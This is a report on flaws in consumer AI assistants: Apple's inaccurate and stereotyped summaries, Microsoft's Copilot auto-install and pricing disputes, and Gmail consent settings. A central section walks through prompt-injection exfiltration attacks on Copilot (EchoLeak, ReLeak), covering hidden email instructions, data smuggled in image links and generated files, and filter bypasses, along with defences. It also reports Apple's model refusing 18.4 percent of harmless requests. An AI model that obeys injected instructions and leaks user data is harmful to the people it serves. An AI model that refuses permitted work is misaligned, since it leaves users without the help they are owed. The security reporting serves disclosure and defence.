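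Another test produced errors closer to the Netanyahu one, where the summary presented as settled something that the original had not. AI Forensics gave the model 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs and a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77 percent of the summaries, the model chose one of the two people, and 67 percent of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 texts about other social groups, it invented a connection in about 135, or 15 percent, and 72 percent of those connections were stereotypical. For example, one text left open which of two clients had tested positive, and the summary said it was the gay client.

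Small models don't have to make this error so often. Google's Gemma3-1B, a third the size of Apple's model, invented connections in 6 percent of the same cases. But AI Forensics wrote its texts to provoke the error and, according to AppleInsider, acknowledged that real messages may be less ambiguous.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) used more ordinary material, 310 items drawn from email, news and technical writing. A second language model rated 86.2 percent of the Apple model's summaries as grounded in the original, the best result among the four small models tested. Apple's model refused to summarise 18.4 percent of the items, all of them harmless, while the other three refused none.

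The researchers also asked whether users could spot the model's mistakes. They trained a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones by visible features such as length and hedging, using about 3,000 short answers that the model had given with high confidence. The classifier scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test used answers to questions, not summaries, but a reader of a one-line summary has even less text to judge by.

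Neither audit measured how often summaries of real news alerts are false. Pandey and colleagues stress that developers can use only the general model, not the adapter that Apple trained and graded for notifications. The results may also soon be out of date, since Apple has announced new on-device models built with Google.

Pandey and colleagues found a check that can run on the phone without showing anyone's data to Apple. The software runs the same question through the model five times and withholds the answer if the results differ. On 76 questions with false premises, this cut confident wrong answers from 75 percent to 2.6 percent. But it uses more battery, and with the check on, the model answered only 28 percent of ordinary factual questions. The check would also miss a mistake that the model makes every time, and the missing "warrant" might be one.

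### Apple's defence and its critics

Apple replied to the BBC that its AI features were in beta, that the summaries were optional and that user feedback was helping to improve them. The first two points are a reasonable partial defence to iPhone owners in 2024, who had turned on Apple Intelligence themselves and could switch off summaries for any app, but they do little to answer the BBC. It had not agreed to take part in a beta test and, like the people whose messages Recall captures, had no say in the setting. User feedback depends on readers noticing the errors, which is hard to do.

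RSF wanted Apple to remove the feature. 9to5Mac's *Call to ban Apple Intelligence summary feature after Luigi Mangione error* quotes Vincent Berthier, the head of RSF's technology desk, saying that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice." After Apple suspended the feature, Berthier demanded that it stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, according to BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Neither language models nor human editors can meet that standard. But a newsroom can see and correct its own mistakes, which the BBC could not do with Apple's.

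Willison (2024), a software developer, argued for the more modest requirement that a person review AI summaries of headlines. No one can do this when each phone generates its own summaries, so the practical way to meet the requirement is to stop summarising news. Google was reportedly planning a similar Android feature that would summarise only conversations.

Apple chose clearer labels instead. If readers notice them, these address the BBC's concern about its name, but someone who trusts a wrong summary is still misinformed. The summaries may also have become more accurate. The 9to5Mac writer Ryan Christoffel used to see about one wrong summary a week in iOS 18, could not recall any since news summaries returned, and found no reports of new controversies. However, heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported that the iOS 26 test version still produced strange ones. The lack of complaints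 is weak evidence of better accuracy, because errors are as hard to detect as before.

The suspension also did not cover summaries of personal messages, although Apple's graders had rated 15.9 percent of message summaries poor, a higher share than for notifications. The Independent describes a light-hearted message about a hike that "killed me", which the phone summarized as an alarming message about suicide. The sender of such a message sees only the original and may never learn what the recipient read.

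## Copilot in Microsoft 365: automatic installation and bundled pricing

Apple had to ship an iOS update to stop its news summaries, but Microsoft has finer controls over Microsoft 365 Copilot. In March 2026 it used them to stop installing the Copilot app on customers' PCs. The app is separate from Word and Excel and combines Copilot's search, chat and agents (assistants that carry out tasks in several steps). Microsoft resumed the installation in June, and business customers' administrators could block it by changing a setting in time. Microsoft also added Copilot to home subscriptions and then raised their price. Regulators in three countries have questioned how openly Microsoft explained the alternatives.

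### A notice in six versions

Microsoft tells administrators about coming changes in its Message Center, which displays only the latest version of each notice. An online archive has kept all six versions of MC1152323, in which Microsoft (2025) announced the automatic installation. On September 12, 2025, Microsoft said it planned to install the app between early October and mid-November on Windows PCs that had the Microsoft 365 desktop programs. It did not revise those dates until November 19, after that period had ended, when it moved the start to early December. An administrator who checked the notice in late October would have thought the rollout was well under way.

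On March 16, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had temporarily disabled automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The app stayed on PCs that already had it. Microsoft gave no reason in the notice, but on its support page it blamed an unspecified "technical issue". Windows Latest's *Microsoft says it won't auto-install Microsoft 365 Copilot app on Windows 11* (2026) speculated that public anger was the real cause. Microsoft's explanation seems likelier, because the company resumed the installation within three months even though the app had not become more popular.

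The June 4 version of the notice gave an unusually detailed schedule. Microsoft had started "Feature Flag1" that day and expected it to take until June 10. A second flag was to run from June 11 to 17, followed from June 18 to 24 by a change to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. A third flag would finish by July 1. Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* (2026) noted that Microsoft had not explained how the flags worked. They may have extended the installation to more PCs in stages, or they may have turned on separate parts of the system that were all required. On June 15 Microsoft replaced the schedule with a single line giving the rollout dates as mid-June to mid-July.

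### Who could refuse the app

The installation skipped customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. According to Microsoft's support page, the exclusion depends on the location of the tenant (the organisation's account) rather than the PC, so a US company's PC in France would get the app. Microsoft gives no reason for the exclusion, but competition law is a plausible one. In September 2025, the month of the original notice, the European Commission settled a bundling case by accepting binding commitments from Microsoft to offer its office suites without the Teams chat program. Administrators in the EEA can still deploy the Copilot app themselves, so it is opt-in for their organisations.

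Microsoft also left out PCs on the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel, the slowest of its update channels. Organisations tend to choose that channel because they need time to test changes, for instance when staff depend on old add-ins. These organisations would probably also have objected most to a program they hadn't requested.

Everyone else got the app unless an administrator opted out in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center, a website for managing the desktop programs. The installer ran in the background and added the app for everyone who used the PC, even if only one of them had previously chosen to install it. The automatic installation ran only once and did not bring the app back after a user removed it.

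Microsoft advised administrators to tell users about the installation in advance "to avoid surprises", and to consider warning their helpdesks. If an administrator did neither, employees would find a new icon in the Start menu without explanation.

### How Microsoft stages a release

Staff and volunteers test each new version of the Microsoft 365 desktop programs before it reaches the Current Channel, which receives features as soon as Microsoft considers them ready. The Monthly Enterprise Channel gets new features on a fixed day each month, and the Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel gets them only twice a year. The Copilot app needed version 2511 of the desktop programs, which reached the Current Channel in early December 2025 and the Monthly Enterprise Channel in January 2026. Each channel therefore serves as a trial for the slower ones, if Microsoft waits long enough between them for problems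 to surface.

A PC can have the new version without the new feature, because code often ships switched off until a feature flag enables it. With such a flag, Microsoft could stop the automatic installation of the Copilot app in March without withdrawing version 2511. Normally, the app could arrive up to seven days after a PC updated to that version.

In its Copilot release notes, Microsoft (2026) also describes a "safe deployment model" in which a feature reaches some users in an organisation before the rest. Two colleagues with the same licence may therefore see different buttons for a while, which can confuse helpdesk staff who have only one version.

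Administrators who want to choose the testers have to run their own pilot. *How to deploy the new Copilot desktop app to pilot users?* (Asböck, 2026) describes how to do this for a newer version of the app with Intune, Microsoft's service for managing PCs. Copilot changes constantly (the release notes for November 4, 2026 cover a single week of updates), so a thorough organisation would need a standing group of testers.

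### What the stages catch and what they miss

A staged rollout is a good way to detect failed installations. If the installer failed on one PC in 1,000 and the first stage covered 100,000 PCs, Microsoft would receive about 100 automatic error reports, many with the same code, before the rollout reached most customers. Microsoft's support page lists one such fault, in which the installer stops with the message "the specified blob doesn't exist", and recommends installing another Microsoft component first. Microsoft has not said whether this fault was related to the halt in March.

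Rare wrong answers are much harder to find. If 1,000 people in an organisation of 10,000 get a new Copilot feature early and each asks it five questions every working day, they ask 25,000 questions in a week. At the earlier example's rate of one bad failure in 100,000 uses, the chance that any of them encounters a failure that week is about 22 percent. If users report only one failure in 100, the chance that the administrator hears of one that week is about 0.25 percent. Microsoft can pool reports from thousands of organisations, so it will learn of the problem sooner.

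Misuse often produces no error. Copilot can draw on any file the user has permission to open, and many organisations had given staff wider permissions than they realised. An employee who asks about colleagues' salaries may get an answer from a spreadsheet that nobody had thought to lock. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering" and recalls AI wandering across SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. A staged rollout would not have flagged this, because the software was working as designed.

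Over-reliance on Copilot can look like success in usage and satisfaction figures. Microsoft told investors in July 2026 that Copilot's satisfaction scores had doubled over three quarters and that conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. An employee who pastes Copilot's summaries into reports without checking them adds to the conversation count and may well be satisfied. Measuring how common this is would require comparing finished work with its sources, or planting errors and seeing who notices, and either would take longer than a week-long rollout stage.

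### The app, the licence and the model

Collab365's *Microsoft will auto-install Copilot app on business PCs again from June* notes that paid Copilot features stay off in the automatically installed app unless the organisation has licences for them. Without a licence, the app mainly offers a more basic chat. Organisations deliberately choose to pay for licences, but they may receive the app without having chosen it.

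The model behind Copilot runs on servers, so it can change without a new installation or licence. A hospital can delay new buttons in Word by keeping its PCs on the slowest update channel, but the model that answers its staff can still change on any day. An administrator who tested Copilot's answers in the spring has little assurance about its answers in the autumn, even if every PC still runs the same version of the app.

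On September 25, 2026, Microsoft presented a Copilot app that merges its consumer and business versions (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*). It has tabs for different kinds of work, including coding and longer tasks that Copilot carries out for the user. Administrators who accepted the installation in June agreed to a more limited program. If Microsoft delivers the additions as ordinary updates, only administrators who follow its notices closely will get to reconsider the installation.

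### Copilot and a higher price for home users

Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions in Australia on October 31, 2024, and in other countries in January 2025. Subscribers got Copilot at once and paid a higher price from their next renewal. The company expected to bring Copilot to most of its 84 million consumer subscribers, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*. Existing subscribers could switch to a cheaper "Classic" plan without Copilot, but new customers could not buy one.

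The Australian prices below come from *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the country's competition regulator. The British prices come from Subscription Insider and from Stanciuc (2026), in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*.

| Plan | Classic, without Copilot | With Copilot | Difference |
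|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, Australia | A$109 a year | A$159 a year | 46 percent |
| Family, Australia | A$139 a year | A$179 a year | 29 percent |
| Personal, UK | £59.99 a year | £84.99 a year | 42 percent |
| Family, UK | £7.99 a month | £10.49 a month | 31 percent |

On October 27, 2025, the ACCC sued Microsoft in Australia's Federal Court for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers whose subscriptions renewed automatically. The case rests on two emails and a blog post that, according to the ACCC, led subscribers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, and did not mention the Classic plans. Subscribers could find those plans only by opening the subscriptions page, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next screen. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plans to keep more people on the more expensive ones.

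The regulator illustrates this with a typical subscriber who bought a Personal plan for A$109 in April 2024. In January 2025 Microsoft emailed the subscriber about the new AI features and the A$159 price. A few days before the renewal date, it sent a reminder that explained how to cancel. The subscription then renewed at the higher price, and the subscriber never learned of the A$109 plan, which appeared during the cancellation process. Few people would start to cancel software that holds their documents just to check for other offers.

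If all 2.7 million customers renewed at the annual rates, Microsoft would receive an extra A$108 million to A$135 million a year. The real loss to consumers is smaller, because some would have chosen Copilot anyway. The maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot determine the benefit, the limit may instead be 30 percent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

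Microsoft first responded that "consumer trust and transparency are top priorities", as quoted in TweakTown's *Australian government sues Microsoft for 'deliberately' hiding Copilot-free Microsoft 365 plans*. In early November 2025 it emailed Australian subscribers an apology and conceded that it could have been clearer about the plans without AI. It offered to refund the price difference to subscribers who switched to a Classic plan by the end of the year. Subscribers who did not act on the email stayed on the more expensive plan without a refund.

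Microsoft can partly defend itself by pointing to its worldwide announcement in January 2025, which said that existing customers could move to a Classic plan. But a subscriber who relied on the two emails would not have known that. The ACCC disputes what Microsoft told customers about their options, not its right to charge more.

The Australian case still appears to be open in early December 2026, with no ruling or settlement announced. Two European regulators have since taken up similar complaints. In June 2026, the Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had made it clear enough that the subscription now included AI services. According to Calatayud's *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*, the authority is also concerned that Microsoft put customers on the more expensive plan by default and made it hard to avoid the increase. Microsoft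 said it would cooperate. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation on July 27 and promises an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft*, 2026). Neither authority has made a finding against Microsoft.

Consumers played a large part in revealing the Classic plans. The ACCC drew on their reports and on discussions in forums such as Reddit, where people described finding the plans while trying to cancel. Like the false headlines attributed to the BBC, the problem did not appear in the distributor's error reports.

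### Microsoft's case for defaults, and the evidence

In its notice, Microsoft justifies the automatic installation mainly by saying that users will "easily discover and engage with productivity-enhancing features". This is a fair argument where an employer already pays for Copilot and some of the staff don't know they have it. Microsoft can also patch the app centrally through the Microsoft Store, or from its own servers if an organisation blocks the Store. Administrators can opt out or deploy the app on their own schedule.

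The patching argument supports updating the app wherever people use it, but not installing it on other PCs, which have nothing to patch. Administrators do have control, but it depends on keeping up with a notice that Microsoft revised five times in nine months. Microsoft's guide to configuring Copilot (2026) recommends ten settings that "improve adoption, satisfaction, and retention", whereas an administrator may care more about the cost of support and the risk of leaks.

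Collab365 objects that users used to choose whether the app appeared on their PCs and that Microsoft is now taking over that choice. It adds that many people will receive an app they have no licence for, when their workday is already crowded with Teams, Outlook and task lists. Foley thinks the merged app is meant to keep customers from switching to rival products. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched similar apps in the preceding weeks, and a program already in the Start menu has an advantage over one that people must download.

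Adoption figures give limited support to the argument that automatic installation helps users discover Copilot. Net additions of paid Copilot licences more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, although automatic installation was off for most of the second quarter. Microsoft then had more than 30 million paid licences. Much of the growth came from large organisations that chose Copilot and did not need an icon in the Start menu to discover it. NHS England, for example, is giving it to 505,000 clinicians and staff after a trial in which, according to Microsoft, it saved participants an average of 43 minutes a day.

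The following quarter fits Microsoft's argument better. Daily users rose by nearly 50 percent shortly after the automatic installation resumed, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But Microsoft was also selling more licences and introducing the merged app, and it has not said how many of the new users first opened Copilot because it had appeared on their PCs. A comparison with organisations in the EEA, where the app did not install itself, would help to separate these causes, but Microsoft has not published its data for one.

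Businesses can see what Copilot costs. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Business Without Microsoft 365* lists a separate licence for smaller firms at $18 per user per month in the first year and $21 after that. Home subscribers paid far less for Copilot, but they could work out how much only if they knew about the Classic plan.

Most subscribers stayed after the price increase. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft's revenue from home subscriptions was 24 percent higher than a year earlier, while the number of subscriptions had grown by 7 percent. Each subscription brought in about 16 percent more on average, and Microsoft attributed part of the growth to the price increase. If the ACCC is right about the emails, many customers renewed because they believed they would otherwise lose Word, Excel and their online storage. Their renewals show that they valued the whole package at the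 new price, but are weak evidence that they wanted Copilot. Microsoft could have measured demand for Copilot by listing the plans with and without it in the renewal email.

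## EchoLeak and the confidential-email fault: data leaks in Copilot

The licensed version of Microsoft 365 Copilot can search anything its user has permission to open, including email, documents and Teams chats. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email from an outsider could make Copilot send such material out of the company. In early 2026 Copilot summarised emails that organisations had labelled confidential, despite policies their administrators had set to prevent this. No attacker was involved, and Microsoft blamed an error in its own code.

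### How a stranger's email reaches the model

A language model's training doesn't teach it about a company's current projects, so Copilot looks up relevant material whenever someone asks a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If an employee asks what is delaying a contract with a supplier, Copilot searches the mail and files that the employee can open and selects the passages that best match the question. It adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives, along with Microsoft's instructions and the employee's question. The model writes its answer as a continuation of all this text.

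Anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text in their inbox, so Copilot may retrieve a stranger's email along with the company's own documents.

The model has no dependable way to tell whose instructions count. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that it treats everything in the prompt as potential instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness: attackers could type commands into a web form, and the database would run them. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, but ordinary language can't be separated so cleanly. "Please send me the latest figures" is a normal sentence in an email, and it becomes an attack only if a model acts on it.

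To steal data, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, text from untrusted sources and a channel to the outside the "lethal trifecta". An office assistant needs private data and incoming mail to be useful, so vendors have concentrated on closing the channels. That is hard in a program that displays web content, because a browser loads an image by sending the image's address to a server, and the address can contain stolen text.

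### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw. The company's cofounder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues had spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. They reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made initial repairs in April and finished in May, according to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, and the public learned of the flaw on June 11.

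The attacker sent an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email, the model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive details from the other material in the prompt and put them into the address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

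Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier screened incoming text for injection attempts, but it let through an email that read like normal business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some kinds of link. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services could pass requests on to other sites.

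Several imperfect layers protect well against accidents but much less well against a patient attacker. If each of three filters independently stopped 99 percent of random attempts, only about one attempt in a million would get past all three. But an attacker with their own Copilot licence can practise against one filter at a time. At the same rates, getting past each filter would take about 100 tries on average, or about 300 in all.

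Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, scoring it 9.3 out of 10 on the industry's standard scale, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The vulnerability record in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) also lists a score of 7.5. That score seems too low because it is calculated as if the damage were confined to the flawed component, while a flaw in Copilot exposes mail and files stored elsewhere.

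Nobody has reported a real theft through EchoLeak. Microsoft said that customers did not need to do anything and that it had no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* notes that Copilot was vulnerable as delivered, so an organisation could be exposed even if its administrator had made no mistake.

### The same weakness in 2026

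The researchers who found EchoLeak, now at the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on December 3, 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each attack began with an email the victim did not need to open, and that Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them.

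The ReLeak attacks differed in how they sent data out. One again used an image, with Microsoft's Bing search service passing on the request. Another had Copilot create a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contained confidential data. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Microsoft's servers sent the data out while processing the file in the background, one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended. The employee did not have to open the file.

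The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs small programs in an environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as cut off from the network. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data straight to an outside server. Microsoft scored this flaw 8.6.

Copilot had gained new abilities since EchoLeak, and data could leak through several of them. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made." Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells protection for AI systems, but Microsoft did have to fix all three flaws. When it published, Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks.

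Attackers may also find such flaws faster now because they can automate the search. According to Antipov, Cato's researchers directed AI agents that wrote test scenarios, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

Researchers at another security company, Varonis, found attacks that required one click. Their SearchLeak attack, made public in June 2026, could take emails, calendar details and files from the business version of Copilot's search. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which phishing filters were unlikely to flag, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026). Varonis also found two flaws in the consumer version of Copilot. One of them, CoSnitch, could reach a victim's Gmail, Google Drive and calendar if the victim had connected them to Copilot, according to Breached.Company.

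### Proposed defences and how they perform in tests

Reddy and Gujral recommend separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, for example by marking everything from outside the organisation and instructing the model never to obey it. They also propose stricter filters, tighter limits on where Copilot's answers can load content from, and access rules based on where a text came from. Under such a rule, Copilot might summarise a stranger's email but could not open internal files while doing so.

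Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These options remove the attacker's way in, but they also make Copilot less useful. A salesperson who mostly corresponds with customers would lose much of its benefit.

Test results depend heavily on how hard the attackers try. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that marking untrusted text, a technique they named spotlighting, cut the success rate of injection attacks from over 50 percent to under 2 percent, but these were prepared attacks that did not adapt to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, including spotlighting, with attacks tailored to each one. Against most of the defences, attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the inventors had reported success rates near zero. The 90 percent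 is the share of test cases in which an attacker eventually succeeded, often after many tries, so it does not mean that nine in ten hostile emails would work.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter and more effective design. One model plans the work from the user's request alone, and another, which cannot take any actions, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden transfers. In a standard test, the system completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84 percent. The design works less well for requests such as "do what this email asks", where the plan itself has to come from the untrusted text.

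These tests are more than a year old and did not use Copilot, so they do not measure its current failure rate. But ReLeak suggests that the gap between prepared and determined attacks still existed in autumn 2026. Browser assistants have the same problem with web pages.

### The emails Copilot should have skipped

Organisations can attach a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to an email or document, and can set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. The policy applies based on the label alone, so it doesn't depend on an uncertain interpretation of the text, as an injection filter does.

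In January 2026 the policy stopped working for two email folders. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a February 3 advisory in which Microsoft says a "code issue" let Copilot Chat pick up labelled items from Sent Items and Drafts. Other folders did not appear to be affected. The two folders can hold some of an employee's most sensitive writing, such as a manager's unsent dismissal letter.

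Customers first reported the fault on January 21, thirteen days before the advisory. CPO Magazine credits the news site Bleeping Computer with bringing it to public attention on February 18, although Office 365 for IT Pros had covered it on February 13. Microsoft fixed it with a configuration update, but emails from before February 20 may have been affected, according to CPO Magazine. The fault therefore seems to have lasted about a month after the first report. It is unclear how long it had existed before then.

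Microsoft did not say how many customers were affected. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* explains that administrators could look up advisory CW1226324 for their own organisation. The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England. According to the newsletter NextWave AI, the NHS said that no patient data had been exposed and that only the people who had written the emails could see what Copilot did with them.

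Microsoft similarly told the press that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. This is probably right for most employees, since they already know what is in their own drafts and sent mail. That makes the fault much less serious than one that showed those emails to colleagues.

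TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* objects that the policy governed what the AI could process, regardless of what the employee was allowed to read. For example, a law firm may have promised a client that no AI system will process the client's papers, and the fault could have broken that promise even if only the responsible lawyer saw the summary. The policy also helps protect against prompt injection, because an attacker cannot make Copilot leak text that never enters the prompt. While the fault lasted, labelled emails in the two folders lacked that protection.

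### Who could have noticed

Specialists found EchoLeak after three months of work, before anyone was known to have abused it. The attack probably would not have shown up in Microsoft's usage data or in a pilot among ordinary employees.

Copilot's popularity helped get the flaw found, because it made the product worth examining. Aim Security sold protection for AI systems, and finding a flaw in one of the best-known office assistants brought it publicity. A less common assistant may have the same weakness without any researcher examining it. The absence of known thefts also doesn't prove that Aim was the first to find the flaw, since a victim would have had little reason to suspect anything.

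The confidential-email fault was discovered during normal use. To notice it, an employee had to ask about something in a labelled email, receive an answer and realise that Copilot should have refused. Few people know their employer's DLP policy well enough to do that. Even the Office 365 for IT Pros writer, who covers such policies professionally, did not notice the fault in his own tenant until Microsoft disclosed it.

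A simple automatic test could have caught the fault. The same author had labelled a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny" as confidential and asked Copilot about it. With the policy working, Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. Microsoft or a careful administrator could run this test every day with a labelled message in each mail folder. A daily test that included Sent Items and Drafts would have shown the fault within a day.

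No equivalent test exists for prompt injection. A DLP policy has a known correct result for every labelled message, whereas attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways. A vendor can check that past attacks no longer work, but this provides little evidence about whether new ones will.

### What a central repair leaves behind

Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft can repair it for every customer at once. No customer stays vulnerable because a user or administrator is slow to install an update. iPhone owners, by contrast, had to download one to stop Apple's false news summaries.

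Repairs are delivered quickly, but preparing them can take months, as the dates for five of the Copilot flaws and one from ReLeak's predecessor show. The dates for Reprompt, the other consumer flaw that Varonis found, come from The Next Web.

| Flaw | Product | What the user had to do | Reported to Microsoft | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | January 2025 | May 2025 |
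| Reprompt | Consumer Copilot | Click a link | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Consumer Copilot | Click a link | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 |
| ReLeak, code interpreter | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | September 17, 2026 |
| ReLeak, generated files | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 11, 2026 |
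| ReLeak, images | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Ask Copilot a question | July 29 to August 20, 2026 | November 15, 2026 |

Customers generally do not know about a flaw while Microsoft is fixing it. Researchers sensibly keep quiet so as not to help attackers, but this means an administrator cannot decide to switch Copilot off in response to the flaw until the fix is ready.

When Microsoft repairs a fault in Copilot, it replaces the old version everywhere, and customers have no copy to investigate. With a program on their own PCs, they can keep the old version, look up when they installed it and test whether an attack would have worked. An organisation that wants to know whether it lost data through Copilot has to rely on its own logs and Microsoft's statement.

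The main log is in Purview, Microsoft's compliance tool. It records who used Copilot, when and in which program, and should list the items Copilot drew on, with their sensitivity labels. It does not contain the text of questions and answers. Microsoft 365 normally stores that in the user's mailbox, where an authorised investigator can search it.

These records are fairly useful for the confidential-email fault, because an administrator can search them for occasions when Copilot used a labelled item that the policy should have blocked. Microsoft could run the same search and give each customer a list of the emails involved. Customers would learn far more from that list than from a notice that their organisation was affected.

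The logs are much weaker evidence about an injection attack. Purview can flag items where Microsoft's classifier detected an injection attempt, but EchoLeak and ReLeak worked because the classifier missed them. The log may show that Copilot used an outsider's email and an internal file for the same answer, but this also happens every day in legitimate work. An investigator would have to read the email to tell whether it was an attack, and would first need a reason to pick it out from thousands of others.

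A company's network logs may not help either. In EchoLeak, the browser contacted an approved Microsoft service, which made the request to the attacker's server, so the company would have seen ordinary traffic to Microsoft. In ReLeak's generated-files attack, the data went out from Microsoft's servers and did not have to cross the company's network. Security software on the PC can also miss such attacks, as it did with Reprompt, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026).

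Purview also deletes standard audit records after 180 days unless the customer pays for longer storage. When the public learned of EchoLeak on June 11, 2025, a customer with standard storage could look back only to mid-December 2024, although businesses had been able to buy Copilot since November 2023. The surviving records may be incomplete, since GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* mentions criticism in September 2025 of a glitch that allowed false audit logs. Administrators therefore cannot rule out that data was taken, even if they find nothing suspicious in the records.

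## Gemini in Gmail and Workspace: consent through settings

Google's Gemini, like Copilot, can draw on a person's email, files and calendar. The best-known dispute about it concerns whether Gmail users agreed to let the model read their mail. Google asks for that agreement through settings called smart features, which are older than Gemini and also control conveniences such as the inbox tabs that separate promotions from personal mail.

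### What each setting controls

Google divides smart features into three independent settings. In Gmail, the setting for Gmail, Chat and Meet is a checkbox on the general settings page, and the other two are behind a button further down.

| Setting | What it lets Google use | What stops when it is off |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Chat and Meet | Content and activity in those three apps, for features within them | Sorting mail into Primary, Social and Promotions; suggested text and quick replies; summary cards for trips and parcels |
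| Google Workspace | Content and activity across all Workspace apps | Gemini's summaries, drafts and searches; flights and invitations from Gmail appearing in Calendar; personalised search in Drive |
| Other Google products | The same content, for features outside Workspace | Restaurant bookings in Maps; tickets and loyalty cards in Wallet; Personal Intelligence, which tailors answers in the Gemini app and Search |

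The Workspace setting, not the one named for Gmail, controls Gemini's summaries and drafts. According to Google's description, a user who unticks the Gmail box to keep Gemini out will lose the inbox tabs but still have Gemini.

The owner of a personal account controls all three settings. In a company, an administrator can choose the default, but employees can override it. An administrator who wants to keep Gemini out of the firm's mail therefore needs a separate control. Google lets administrators turn off Gemini individually in Gmail, Drive, Docs, Meet and Chat, though only in some editions of Workspace. They can also restrict Workspace Intelligence, a system that searches a user's apps for background to a request. It draws on Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Chat but uses only content the user is already allowed to view, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises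 privacy while running on your data* (2026). If an administrator excludes Drive from Workspace Intelligence, employees can still ask Gemini about a file they have open.

### Off in France, on in Canada

Smart features are off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and on by default everywhere else. For organisations, the default depends on the location of the domain. Google can evidently run Gmail with the features on or off by default, so turning them on elsewhere is a business decision.

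Google tells users that when they "turn on" a setting, they "agree" to the use of their content. That is accurate in France, where someone has to tick the box, but in Canada the box is ticked by default, so many users never actively agreed.

Even in Europe, consent covers only part of what Google does with users' content. In the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, Google relies on consent to provide the personalised features. Once a setting is on, Google may also use the user's content to improve those features, relying on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that does not require consent. A French user who wants Google to add flights to her calendar cannot refuse this second use without giving up the feature. If she later turns the setting off, Google stops using her content for improvement but may keep what its systems have already learned from it.

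### From paid add-on to free feature

In January 2025 Google split one of its settings into two. The original setting covered personalisation in other Google products, according to 9to5Google's *New settings for ‘Google Workspace smart features’ control how apps use your*. Kim (2025), a Google vice president, announced the change in *Updated smart feature settings give users increased choice and control*, and said that it gave users more choice and did not alter how Google handled their data. Users could now control Gemini's work inside Workspace separately from loyalty cards in Wallet.

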